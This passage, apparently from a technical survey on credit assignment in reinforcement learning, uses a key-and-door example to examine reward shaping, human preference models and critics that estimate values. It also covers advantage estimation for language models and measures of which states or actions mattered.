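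This changes what a reward model learns. In their later paper on optimal advantage, Knox and colleagues point out that the standard training method fits a sum of per-step numbers to the choices, whatever those numbers stand for. The fitted numbers approximate the reward if people judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage if they judge by regret. With regret, the successful key-and-door run gets (0, 0, 0) because every action in it is optimal, and the agent gets −10 for ignoring the key or for walking away from the door while holding the key. These are the rewards from the flat version of the task in the previous section, where the potential of each state was its value under optimal play.

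So comparisons of clips may determine one set of numbers without determining what they mean. The measurement with a zero-length clip works just as well for a judge who uses regret, but it then recovers the step's optimal advantage rather than its reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the advantage determines the reward only up to shaping and S′-redistribution. With such a judge, even unlimited comparisons of clips can't distinguish underlying rewards of (0, 0, 10) from (10, 0, 0).

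Training an agent on the optimal advantage as if it were a reward does surprisingly little harm. The best policies stay the same, and in experiments by Knox and colleagues agents learned faster from it than from the true reward, because each step's reward already shows which action is best. Errors in the learned version can cause problems, however. The true optimal advantage is never positive, so an agent can't gain by going round in a loop. If errors give some loop a positive total, the agent can do best by circling forever, and if they give every loop a negative total, it may end an episode that it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared agents trained on the learned function as a reward with agents that chose the action with the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method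 would do better.

### What people actually do

To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The subjects learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers excluded 58 subjects because of their answers to a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The other 50 supplied the 1,812 preferences.

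Since the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and test how well each predicted the answers. They measured the average prediction loss on answers held out from fitting, where lower is better:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Weighted mix of start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 |

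The fitted weights in the weighted mix were −0.53 for the value of the first state, 1 for partial return and 0.94 for the value of the last state. In the same order, the weights would be −1, 1 and 1 for pure regret, and 0, 1 and 0 for pure partial return. The subjects thus gave the value of a clip's last state almost as much weight as the rewards inside the clip, and gave the value of its first state about half the weight that regret gives it.

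This is good evidence against pure partial return, at least for this task. The evidence for regret is weaker. Its loss of 0.573 means that it gave the subjects' answers a typical probability of about 56%, compared with 54% for partial return, although some loss was unavoidable because subjects could answer "same". The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the two models make different predictions, so the difference may be smaller for ordinary clips. Because nothing in the task was random, the study could not separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. Regret gives a lucky and an unlucky attempt at the sticking door the same score, while a person might well prefer the attempt that opens the door.

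Other papers model people's preferences differently. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses a bootstrapped return, which adds the value of a clip's last state to its rewards but leaves out the value of the first state. *SP3O* (2026) notes that most work still assumes partial return, and proposes a model between partial return and regret.

People may not have one fixed way of judging clips. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to push people towards particular preference models. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret, or training them to use one of the two, brought their answers close to the chosen model. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but significantly only for some models in some settings. In a follow-up, subjects trained on one task did not reliably apply the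 training to a new one, perhaps because of fatigue. If the labelling interface can shift people from partial return towards regret, it can also shift the learned numbers from rewards towards advantages.

The two models predict the same choices when nothing is random and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The first states then have equal values and the last states have a value of zero, so the clips differ only in their partial returns. But comparing whole episodes like these doesn't determine the shaping. Comparing shorter clips can determine it, but only if we know how much weight people give to what happens outside the clip.

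### Using the reward in a new environment

Rewards that fit the training data equally well can lead to different behavior, some of it harmful, when the environment changes. For the door that sticks half the time, trying it is worth 10 on average under both the original rewards (20 for opening, 0 for sticking) and the redistributed ones (−20 for opening, 40 for sticking), so we can't tell them apart from demonstrations. If someone oils the door and it opens 90% of the time, trying it is worth 18 under the original rewards but 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 40 = −14 under the redistributed ones, so an agent trained on the redistributed rewards walks away.

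Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large. The redistributed rewards for an action must have the right average under the old transition probabilities. If the new probabilities are different, we can always choose rewards that also have any average we want under the new ones. For the door, rewards of 1,247.5 for opening and −1,227.5 for sticking still average 10 in the old environment, but they average 1,000 after the oiling. The result applies to any data that depend on the reward only through action values, including demonstrations and judgements by regret.

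The problem disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, since the possible next states then have no separate rewards, but that assumption may be wrong for the task. Noisy comparisons by partial return also avoid the problem, because they reveal the rewards for opening and sticking separately. But they provide no information about transitions that were impossible in training and become possible later.

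Demonstrations from several environments can narrow down the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Cao and colleagues did this by assuming that the reward depended only on the state and action. When rewards can also depend on the next state, data from more environments can limit S′-redistribution but can't rule out shaping, because shaping leaves all advantages unchanged whatever the transition probabilities, as long as the discount is the same.

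### People who discount differently

If rewards aren't discounted exponentially, a plan that looks worthwhile at first can stop looking worthwhile partway through. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the problem with a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. With k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying the membership looks worthwhile. Once the person has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home seems better.

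Such a person's behavior depends on how they handle the conflict. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. A naïve one buys the membership and then goes home, and a sophisticated one foresees this and never buys it. Skalse and Abate prove that demonstrations from noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated types determine the reward only up to a counterpart of shaping. This counterpart changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount but, unlike ordinary shaping, has no simple formula.

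They also prove that this freedom becomes harmful when someone uses the learned reward with a different discount. The result covers nearly all tasks of limited length in which the agent has some influence over where it goes. If the demonstrator and the trained agent give different weights to a reward one step away, any true reward has an alternative that explains the demonstrations equally well but gives the agent different best policies. Ordinary discounting can cause this. A demonstrator who doesn't discount behaves the same under (0, 0, 10) and under the (−50, 0, 60) version from the previous section, but an agent trained on the second with γ = 0.9 ignores the key.

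## Which quantities are the same for every equivalent reward?

Shaping can set the reward for taking the key to 10, 0 or −20, but it can't change how much better taking the key is than ignoring it. If the agent will flip a coin at the door, its expected return is 5 higher if it takes the key than if it ignores it, under every shaped version of the reward. Differences like this are better candidates for credit than the rewards, because they don't depend on a potential that nobody can observe.

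### Values shift and advantages stay the same

Take a reward R and its shaped version R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and compute V, Q and A for both under the same comparison policy. Since shaping lowers the remaining return from a state s by Φ(s) on every run, it lowers the average by the same amount:

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

The action value is the expected reward for the step plus the discounted value of the next state. Substituting the shaped reward and the shaped value gives

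Q′(s, a) = E[R′(s, a, s′) + γV′(s′)]

= E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − γΦ(s′)]

= E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − Φ(s)

= Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The γΦ(s′) that shaping adds to the reward cancels the γΦ(s′) that it takes away from the value of the next state. What remains is a shift of −Φ(s), which is the same for every action in the state. It therefore drops out of the gap between any two action values in that state, and out of the advantage:

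A′(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − Φ(s)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = A(s, a)

The temporal-difference error, written δ, also stays the same. It is the reward for a step plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one:

δ′ = R′(s, a, s′) + γV′(s′) − V′(s)

= R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − γΦ(s′) − V(s) + Φ(s)

= R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ

Averaged over the possible next states, the temporal-difference error is the advantage. When nothing is random, the two are the same number.

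Skalse and colleagues credit Ng and colleagues with proving the shifts in V and Q for optimal policies and note that the proof extends easily to any policy. Their proof also shows that the potential connecting two rewards with the same advantages is the difference between the rewards' value functions, V − V′.

The next table repeats the calculation from the first section for two shaped versions of the key-and-door run. The comparison policy again has a 50% chance of taking each option at both choices.

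| | Take the key | Walk the corridor | Open the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version (10, 0, 0)** | | | |
| V of the state before the step | 2.5 | −5 | −5 |
| Q of the action | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Advantage | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Version (−20, 30, 0)** | | | |
| V of the state before the step | 2.5 | 25 | −5 |
| Q of the action | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Advantage | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |

In both versions, opening the door with the key gives 0 and walking away gives −10, so being at the door with the key is worth −5. In the second version, the corridor is worth 30 − 5 = 25 and taking the key is worth −20 + 25 = 5, the same as under the original reward. The corridor's value differs by 30 between the versions, but the advantages are the same.

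The three advantages add up to 7.5, which is the return of 10 minus the start's value of 2.5. Pan and Schölkopf show that this holds for any run in a task without randomness, whichever policy produced the run (with a discount, the advantage at step t is multiplied by γᵗ). If the agent takes the key and then walks away, for example, the sum is 2.5 + 0 − 5 = −2.5, which is the return of 0 minus the same 2.5. The flat version (0, 0, 0) also gives 7.5, because its return is 0 and its start is worth −7.5. The advantages split up the difference between a run's return and the average, and shaping can't change that difference.

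### Sums over episodes, clips and loops

Shaping also leaves some comparisons of summed rewards unchanged, and these don't require a comparison policy. For example, the difference in return between episodes from the same start stays the same, so the successful run's return is still 10 higher than that of each of the other three.

Another such quantity is the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length that start in the same state and end in the same state, because shaping changes a clip's total only through its length and its first and last states. Opening the door and walking away both lead from the door to the end of the episode, so with the key their rewards differ by 10 in every version. Taking the key and ignoring it lead to different states, so the difference between their rewards is 0, 10 or −20 depending on the version.

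Jenner and colleagues test for shaping with the shortest useful comparisons of this kind, which are between two-step paths with the same first and last states. They call such a pair of paths a diamond. On a grid, going up and then right forms a diamond with going right and then up. The difference between the two paths' reward sums is the discrete version of what physicists call curl, and it is zero for pure shaping. The converse also holds if, after any two alternative moves from the same state, the agent can reach a common state from both resulting states with one more move. Two rewards with the same difference on every diamond can then differ only by shaping.

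The key-and-door task doesn't satisfy this condition, because the runs with and without the key don't rejoin until the end. If a designer adds 10 for taking the key and never subtracts it later, the test doesn't detect the change, because no diamond includes that step. Comparing whole episodes would reveal it.

When γ is 1, the total reward around a loop is also invariant, because the potential terms cancel. When γ is less than 1, these terms change the discounted total reward for an n-step loop that starts and ends in s by (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s).

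### What a single step's reward leaves open

None of the features people usually read from a reward plot is invariant. As in the shaped versions of the successful run, the sign, size and rank of a step's reward can all change, and the peak can move to another step or disappear. The reward can be almost any size because the potential of the next state can be chosen freely, unless the step ends the episode or returns to the same state.

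A plot of values has the same problem. In the version (10, 0, 0), the value drops from 2.5 to −5 when the agent takes the key, although the advantage of doing so is +2.5. A change in value is guaranteed to equal the advantage only if the step's reward is zero, nothing is random and there is no discount. In general, the advantage is the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state.

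### Average, skill and luck

When chance plays a part, the advantages no longer account for the whole difference between a run's return and the average. Pan and Schölkopf explain the rest by treating chance as a second agent, which they call nature. After the agent acts, nature picks the next state according to the task's transition probabilities. Nature's pick has an advantage of its own, which is the value of the state it picked minus the average value of the states it could have picked:

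B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a]

The return of any run then splits into three parts:

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗA(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ γᵗ⁺¹B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

They read these as the average return, the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of nature's (luck).

Suppose the door sticks half the time and, if it opens, the agent collects 20 on the next step. Trying the door with the key is still worth 10 on average, so the values up to that point and the advantages do not change. If the door opens, the return of 20 splits into 2.5 for the average, 7.5 for skill and 10 for luck. If it sticks, the return is 0 because luck contributes −10 instead. The agent's skill score is the same either way, as it should be, because the agent took the same actions.

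Pan and Schölkopf assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Shaping breaks this assumption because it adds a term that depends on the next state. For example, if the open door has a potential of 20, the agent gets its reward of 20 as soon as the door opens and nothing on the following step. Both possible next states then have a value of 0, so B is 0 whether the door opens or sticks, and the formula attributes nothing to luck.

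A different definition of luck avoids this. It is a derivation from the formulas above, not a result in Pan and Schölkopf's paper. Define luck as the temporal-difference error minus the advantage:

L(s, a, s′) = δ − A(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

Shaping changes neither the temporal-difference error δ nor the advantage A, so it doesn't change the luck L = δ − A. Luck averages zero over the possible next states, and it equals γB when the reward doesn't depend on the next state. The discounted temporal-difference errors of a run sum to G − V(s₀), so the average, the skill and the luck add up to the return. In the shaped version of the sticking door, the temporal-difference error is 20 − 5 = 15 if the door opens and 0 − 5 = −5 if it sticks. Subtracting the advantage of 5 gives a luck of 10 or −10, the same as before shaping.

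S′-redistribution does change luck. With rewards of −20 for opening and 40 for sticking, trying the door is still worth 10, but the luck is −30 if it opens and 30 if it sticks. Demonstrations can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution, so no number of them can show whether the agent was lucky that the door opened. Noisy comparisons of whole episodes can show this if judges follow the logistic formula.

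### What survives each kind of change

The table shows how the transformations from the previous section affect each quantity. "Can change" means that the transformation changes the quantity in some tasks. If nothing is random, S′-redistribution has no effect on any transition that can happen.

| Quantity | Shaping | S′-redistribution | Scaling by c > 0 | Any change that keeps the optimal actions |
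|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of one step | Can change | Can change | Times c | Can change |
| V(s) | Falls by Φ(s) | Same | Times c | Can change |
| Q(s, a) | Falls by Φ(s) | Same | Times c | Can change |
| Gap between action values in one state | Same | Same | Times c | Can change |
| Advantage | Same | Same | Times c | Can change |
| Temporal-difference error | Same | Can change | Times c | Can change |
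| Luck (δ − A) | Same | Can change | Times c | Can change |
| Difference between episodes with the same start | Same | Can change | Times c | Can change |
| Difference between equal-length clips with the same end states | Same | Can change | Times c | Can change |
| Total round a loop, at γ = 1 | Same | Can change | Times c | Can change |
| Set of optimal actions | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Scaling all rewards by a positive constant preserves the signs, order and ratios of the advantages, so it has little effect on how we interpret credit. If all rewards triple, the advantages become (7.5, 0, 15), and opening the door still has twice the advantage of taking the key.

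The last column uses the previous section's reward of 1 for taking the key and 1 for opening the door with it. This reward keeps the same best action in every state but changes the advantages. For the coin-flipping policy, the advantages on the successful run are now (0.75, 0, 0.5), so taking the key has a larger advantage than opening the door.

Even the sign of the advantage can change. Suppose the reward is 1 for opening the door with the key, −10 for walking away from it with the key, and 0 for everything else. The agent should still take the key and open the door. But an agent that chooses by coin flip has an expected return of (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 when it is at the door with the key, so taking the key has an advantage of −2.25 under this policy.

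If we know only that a learned reward has the right optimal actions, we can therefore infer only those actions from it. If we measure advantages against an optimal policy, an advantage of zero marks an optimal action under every such reward, but the sizes of the negative advantages are still arbitrary. Rewards learned from optimal demonstrations have this limitation, no matter how many demonstrations are used.

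### Estimating advantages by sampling

We can calculate every advantage exactly in the key-and-door example, but we have to estimate them in large tasks. Much of the recent evidence on how well this works comes from language models that solve mathematics problems. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The only reward comes at the end, and is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a partial solution is therefore the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the advantage of a token is the change in this probability when the token is added, because the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state.

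The most direct method is to go back to a state, let the policy continue from there many times, and average the returns. *ProAct* (2026) notes that this estimate is unbiased and that more samples reduce its variance. But sampling from a language model is slow. In *ProAct*'s tests, a model with 4 billion parameters took three to six seconds to reason about and choose a single action. *ProAct* therefore samples continuations from a random policy, which can play more than 1,000 games of 2048 in under three seconds. The resulting values are for random play, so they describe a different comparison policy.

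Estimating a small advantage takes many samples. If a partial solution succeeds half the time, an average over 8 continuations has a standard error of about 0.18, and an average over 128 has one of about 0.04. An advantage is the difference between two such averages, so with 128 continuations each, its standard error is about 0.06. Measuring an advantage of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 20,000 continuations from each state.

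Wang and colleagues used 128 continuations at each of nine points in each solution, from 10% to 90% of its length. This took about 5.9 million continuations for only 64 problems. In one solution, the probability of success fell by 0.992 when the model wrongly claimed that "The only solution is x=0". A change that large is easy to measure, but for more than half of the stretches between neighbouring points, the estimated change was zero or no larger than its standard error. The method can find a disastrous step, but it is far too noisy to rank ordinary tokens.

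### Learned critics

A critic can estimate these values with less compute. It is a model that learns to predict the value of a state from the outcomes of past runs, and once trained, it can give a value for every token without sampling continuations. Wang and colleagues compared the critics from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, with their sampled values. The critics correctly predicted the direction of the change between neighbouring points 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, which is about as accurate as random guessing. For the false claim about x=0, the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

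Noise in the sampled values pulls such scores towards 50%, but it can't fully explain them, because in a separate test with a fixed policy, standard critics scored only about 51% even on changes larger than one standard error. Wang and colleagues' own critic adds up each token's contribution to the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. They derive this form from Bayes' rule, under which each new token changes the log-odds by the logarithm of its probability in solutions that will succeed divided by its probability in solutions that will fail. Their critic scored 53.9% in the same test, which is better but still a poor basis for reading credit from individual steps.

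Larger critics may not solve the problem. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained standard critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten random seeds per size. The error didn't fall reliably with size, and it varied sharply between seeds. They argue that some value functions need more sequential computation than a model can do in a single pass. Their alternative critic generates reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It reduced the mean squared error from 0.067 to 0.053 on problems like those in training, and from 0.052 to 0.025 on harder competition problems. Training with it takes about 2.1 times as much compute per iteration as standard PPO.

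Their ranking test is more relevant to credit. Each critic had to pick the best of several possible next segments of a solution. The segments start from the same state, so the one with the highest value also has the highest advantage.

| Number of segments | Chance | Standard critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

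Both critics do better than chance, but with four segments even the better one picks the wrong segment about half the time. Shan and colleagues also asked GPT-5, a much stronger model than the one solving the problems, to estimate the values without special training. Its squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt included the solver's size and average success rate. The value of a partial solution depends on what this particular solver would do next, so judging the solution itself is not enough to estimate it.

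Results outside mathematics are mixed too. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) tested a standard critic on customer-service tasks. The critic explained 41% of the variance in returns on the retail tasks it was trained on and 28% on unfamiliar airline tasks. These figures understate its accuracy, since even a perfect critic can't predict the random part of a single run's return.

### Showing the critic other attempts

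In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the critic both the partial solution and other attempts by the same policy at the same problem, each with its reward. The average of those rewards is already an estimate of the value at the start, and the attempts show what the policy tends to do. Prediction loss falls by about 10% each time the number of attempts doubles.

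The attempts must not include the run being assessed. If the critic's input includes how that run ended, it can predict the outcome at every token, and all the advantages become zero. Manvi and colleagues trained such a critic as a check. Its training loss was zero, and its values did not correlate with those of their main critic.

To measure accuracy, they took nine states from each of 16 solutions and compared the predictions with averages over 8 sampled continuations. The mean squared errors were:

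| Part of the solution | Standard critic | Critic with other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the middle third, the standard critic did worse than always answering 0.5, which would give a squared error of at most 0.25. The new critic did much better, but its error of 0.12 is still large. Sampling noise in the 8 continuations accounts for at most about 0.03 of it, which leaves about 0.09, or a typical error of about 0.3 in a probability. Advantages may be more accurate than this suggests, because an error that neighbouring states share cancels when we subtract their values.

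There is indirect evidence that this happens. PPO's λ setting, between 0 and 1, controls how much its advantage estimates rely on the critic. At λ = 0, the estimate is the temporal-difference error alone. When Manvi and colleagues lowered λ from 0.99 to 0, accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell from 17.3% to 11.5% with the standard critic, but rose from 16.6% to 29.3% with the new one. The new critic's step-by-step differences must therefore contain useful information. The experiments used one small model and only mathematics problems. The critic also stayed fixed during training, so the results don't show how well it would track a changing policy.

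Other methods combine several sources of information. *FOCUS* (2026) samples continuations only from selected states and averages their results with the critic's prediction, weighting the prediction as a fixed number of extra observations. Pan and Schölkopf fit the average, skill and luck together, using recorded runs that may come from other policies. They prove that the solution is unique if the data cover every possible transition. But their method must also learn the transition probabilities, which adds computation and another source of error.

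### Matching the critic to the reward

At λ = 1, PPO's estimate for each step is the run's remaining return minus the critic's value. On the successful key-and-door run, this gives (7.5, 5, 5) in every shaped version. The corridor gets 5 because the agent later opened the door. Over many runs the corridor's estimate averages zero, since half the time the agent walks away and the corridor gets −5, but a plot of a single run would be misleading. Subtracting each estimate from the one before it recovers the advantages of the first two steps, 2.5 and 0.

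*Le Critique* (2026) points out that at λ = 1 even a poor critic only adds noise and leaves the average direction of training correct, whereas at a lower λ the critic's errors bias training. So a critic can be good enough for training an agent but useless for measuring credit.

An accurate critic can also give wrong advantages if its values belong to a different version of the reward. The table shows the temporal-difference errors on the successful run when the reward and the values come from the same version and when they come from different versions.

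| Reward | Values computed from | Take the key | Walk the corridor | Open the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 10) | (0, 0, 10) | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| (10, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| (10, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 10) | 12.5 | 0 | −5 |
| (0, 0, 10) | (10, 0, 0) | −7.5 | 0 | 15 |

Opening the door looks like a mistake in the third row, and taking the key looks like one in the fourth. Taking the key even looks worse than ignoring it, which would get −2.5, so an agent trained on these numbers at λ = 0 would learn to leave the key behind. Every row adds up to 7.5, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the error. The mismatch puts back the shaping term that should have cancelled.

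This could easily happen with a learned reward, since two reward models trained on the same comparisons may differ by an unknown potential. A critic trained on one would then give wrong advantages for the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that critics for language models often predict the reward model's score together with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so their values don't match the score alone. It is safest to estimate the values again from whichever reward is in use. If someone has added a known potential, it is enough to subtract Φ(s) from the critic's value for each state.

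## Do those quantities say which moments mattered?

If an arbitrary potential can change a number, the number can't measure credit. But a number that no potential can change may still not measure credit. For example, shaping doesn't affect a rule that gives every step a credit of 0, but that rule doesn't show which steps mattered. The advantage is a better candidate, but it depends on the comparison policy, so the same run can have different advantages under different comparison policies.

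### One run, several comparison policies

The next table keeps the key-and-door task, its rewards and the successful run fixed. Only the comparison policy changes.

| Comparison policy | Take the key | Walk the corridor | Open the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key half the time, always opens | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the key, opens half the time | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Flips a coin at both choices | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
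| Optimal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An advantage compares the agent's action with what the comparison policy does on average in the same state, assuming that this policy makes every later choice. If the comparison policy always opens the door, opening it earns no credit, so all the credit goes to taking the key. If the comparison policy is optimal, no step gets any credit, because the agent did only what that policy would have done. These zeros mean that the agent made no mistakes, but some of its choices still mattered, since either of two wrong choices would have lost it the whole reward.

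More generally, suppose the comparison policy takes the key with probability p and opens the door with probability q. Being at the door with the key is then worth 10q, and the start is worth 10pq, so

A(take the key) = 10q − 10pq = 10q(1 − p)

A(open the door) = 10 − 10q = 10(1 − q)

The two choices can share the credit in any proportion. With p = ½ and q = ⅔, each gets 3⅓, which fits Schubert's view that strictly necessary actions deserve equal credit. Choosing the comparison policy still leaves much less freedom than shaping did. Whatever p and q are, the corridor gets 0, neither choice gets less than 0, and the total is at most 10, so no comparison policy gives (0, 10, 0) or (−20, 30, 0). Anyone who computes an advantage can also report which policy they used, but nobody can observe the potential in a learned reward.

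Pignatelli and colleagues allow for this choice in their general definition. They treat a measure of credit as a function of an action, a goal and a context, and the context can include the policy to follow when the agent doesn't take the action.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, 2026) show the same dependence in DoorKey, where an agent on a 5-by-5 grid must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They take an optimal run of 13 steps, replace some of its actions with those of a baseline policy, and simulate what would have happened. They then divide the effect among the steps using the Shapley value, a rule for dividing up a joint result.

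With a baseline that acts at random, the credit is nearly even because every step had to be right, but it tapers off after the door, where even a random agent often reaches the goal by chance. With a baseline that follows the shortest path but ignores walls, the steps after the door get about 0, since the baseline would have taken them anyway. The credit goes to picking up the key, unlocking the door and the steps in the first room that the baseline gets wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that their values measure credit "relative to the baseline policy, not in absolute terms", though the key and the door got similar credit with both baselines.

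### What a wrong choice would have cost

Another approach measures how much was at stake in each state by the gap between the best and worst action values. With optimal play afterwards, the gaps on the successful run are (10, 0, 10). Ignoring the key would have reduced the return by 10, and so would walking away from the door. The gaps add up to 20, twice the return, because each is calculated with the other choice made correctly, so both count the same reward. They can't be shares of the return, but they match the intuition that the run had two critical choices.

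*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses this gap to measure a state's importance, with action values computed under the agent's own policy. For an agent that chooses actions by coin flip, the gaps are (5, 0, 10), so this measure depends on the policy too, though shaping doesn't affect it.

*HIGHLIGHTS*, by Amir and Amir, used the measure to summarise agents that play a version of Pac-Man. Each summary contained five clips of 40 steps around the most important states from 50 simulated games. People choosing an agent to play on their behalf were significantly more likely to pick the better one after seeing these summaries than after seeing random clips or the first clips of play. A variant that avoided similar clips worked even better. *HIGHLIGHTS* is still a standard point of comparison, for example in the user study of *From Actions to Words* (2025). The result is good evidence that high-stakes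 states show how able an agent is, but weaker evidence that they decided those games.

The gap also depends on the worst available action. If the agent could throw the key away in the corridor, the optimal gaps would become (10, 10, 10), and the corridor would look as important as the two real choices. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to the number of possible actions. In the Pac-Man scenarios of *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the measure selected states where Pac-Man was right next to food, because eating and turning away have very different values there.

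Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, instead call a state critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold. Under optimal play, the differences in the key-and-door example are (5, 0, 5). Their other definition uses only the policy, and a state is critical if the policy strongly favours a few actions. An ordinary optimal policy may always pick one action, which would make every state critical, so they train agents to act as randomly as they can without losing much reward. Shaping can't change the first measure, and it can change the second only by changing what the agent learns.

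In their first study, the researchers asked 72 people which moments were critical. The participants looked at six positions from the video game Pong and agreed that only two required a particular action. In both, the paddle had to move at once to reach the ball. This fits the idea of a gap in action values, but the researchers had chosen a game in which the critical moments are obvious.

Participants then saw the states that a policy supposedly treated as critical, along with its actions there. The researchers had assembled these sets by hand so that each contained at most one error. A wrong action sharply reduced people's trust, but a missing critical state or a harmless state in the set had no significant effect on their ratings. Almost half of those who had seen the policy act correctly in positions like the two critical ones would still have taken control there. People seem to use such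 explanations mainly to spot bad actions, and much less to check whether the agent recognizes which states matter.

### A second chance to take the key

Measures that change one action at a time have trouble when the agent has a backup. Suppose a second key lies in the corridor, and the agent can pick it up whether or not it has the first. On one successful run, the agent takes the first key, leaves the second and opens the door. The optimal gaps are now (0, 0, 10), with zeros for both key decisions even though no run succeeds without a key. The first gap is zero because the agent could have taken the second key instead, and the second is zero because it already had a key.

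If the agent ignores the first key and takes the second, the gaps are (0, 10, 10). The task required a key in both runs, but only the last chance to take one counts as important.

Advantages can also become very small. For the policy that flips a coin at every choice, the corridor is worth 2.5 without a key and 5 with one. The start is therefore worth 3.75, and taking the first key has an advantage of 1.25, half of what it was with a single key. Each further chance to take a key halves the advantage again, so with ten chances it is about 0.005.

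Philosophers of causation know this problem from cases of overdetermination. Two marksmen fire at once, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. If we test each shot by asking whether the victim would have lived without it, neither seems to be a cause. The second key is closer to a variant called preemption, in which the second marksman would have fired only if the first had not.

One common repair is to consider both keys together, since an agent that can take neither loses the whole 10. The other is to hold the backup fixed. Given that the agent left the second key, it would have lost the 10 by ignoring the first. In reinforcement learning, this second repair amounts to choosing another comparison policy. Against a policy that takes the first key half the time, never takes the second and always opens the door, the advantages are (5, 0, 0) again. But we have to know which backup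 to switch off before we can choose this policy.

Tests by intervention also have this problem. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* criticises most existing step rewards for language-model agents as correlational, because they reward steps that look like retrieval or checking. It proposes estimating how much a step contributes to success under a specified intervention, such as deleting the step. This is a more direct test than looking at a reward plot, but if the agent would make up for the missing step later, deleting it has no effect on success.

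In *Contrastive Retrospection*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023) look for steps that success depends on. Having a key at the door is one such step because every successful run includes it, however many chances the agent had to get a key. This identifies the requirement but not the action that met it.

### Average effects and single runs

*Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) makes a good argument for reading advantages as credit. In statistics, the causal effect of a treatment is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome with another treatment. An agent often has more than two actions, so it isn't obvious which alternative to use. Pan and colleagues compare the action with what would normally happen under the agent's policy. The effect of an action on the expected return is then Q − V, the advantage. They can leave out the usual methods of causal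 inference because they assume that the agent sees the full state, so no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Recent work such as *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on their method.

Pan and colleagues also prove that an advantage doesn't depend on what the policy does after the action has stopped affecting expected future rewards. In a chain where every action gives its reward immediately and has no later effects, the action value changes whenever the policy changes at any later state, but the advantage depends only on the policy in the current state. The key matters until the agent reaches the door, so q appears in the formula for taking the key. In the game Breakout, advantages changed less than action values as the policy learned. They warn, however, that advantages are also unstable in tasks that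 branch like a tree, where actions lead to completely different futures, as taking or ignoring the only key does.

Pignatelli and colleagues, by contrast, do not list causality among the advantage's properties. Part of the disagreement seems to be over whether the question is about an action's average effect or its effect in a particular run. The advantage measures the average effect of an action from a given state. Under the coin-flipping policy, taking the key has an advantage of 2.5 even if the agent later walks away from the door, so we can't tell from the advantage whether taking the key contributed to the outcome of a particular run.

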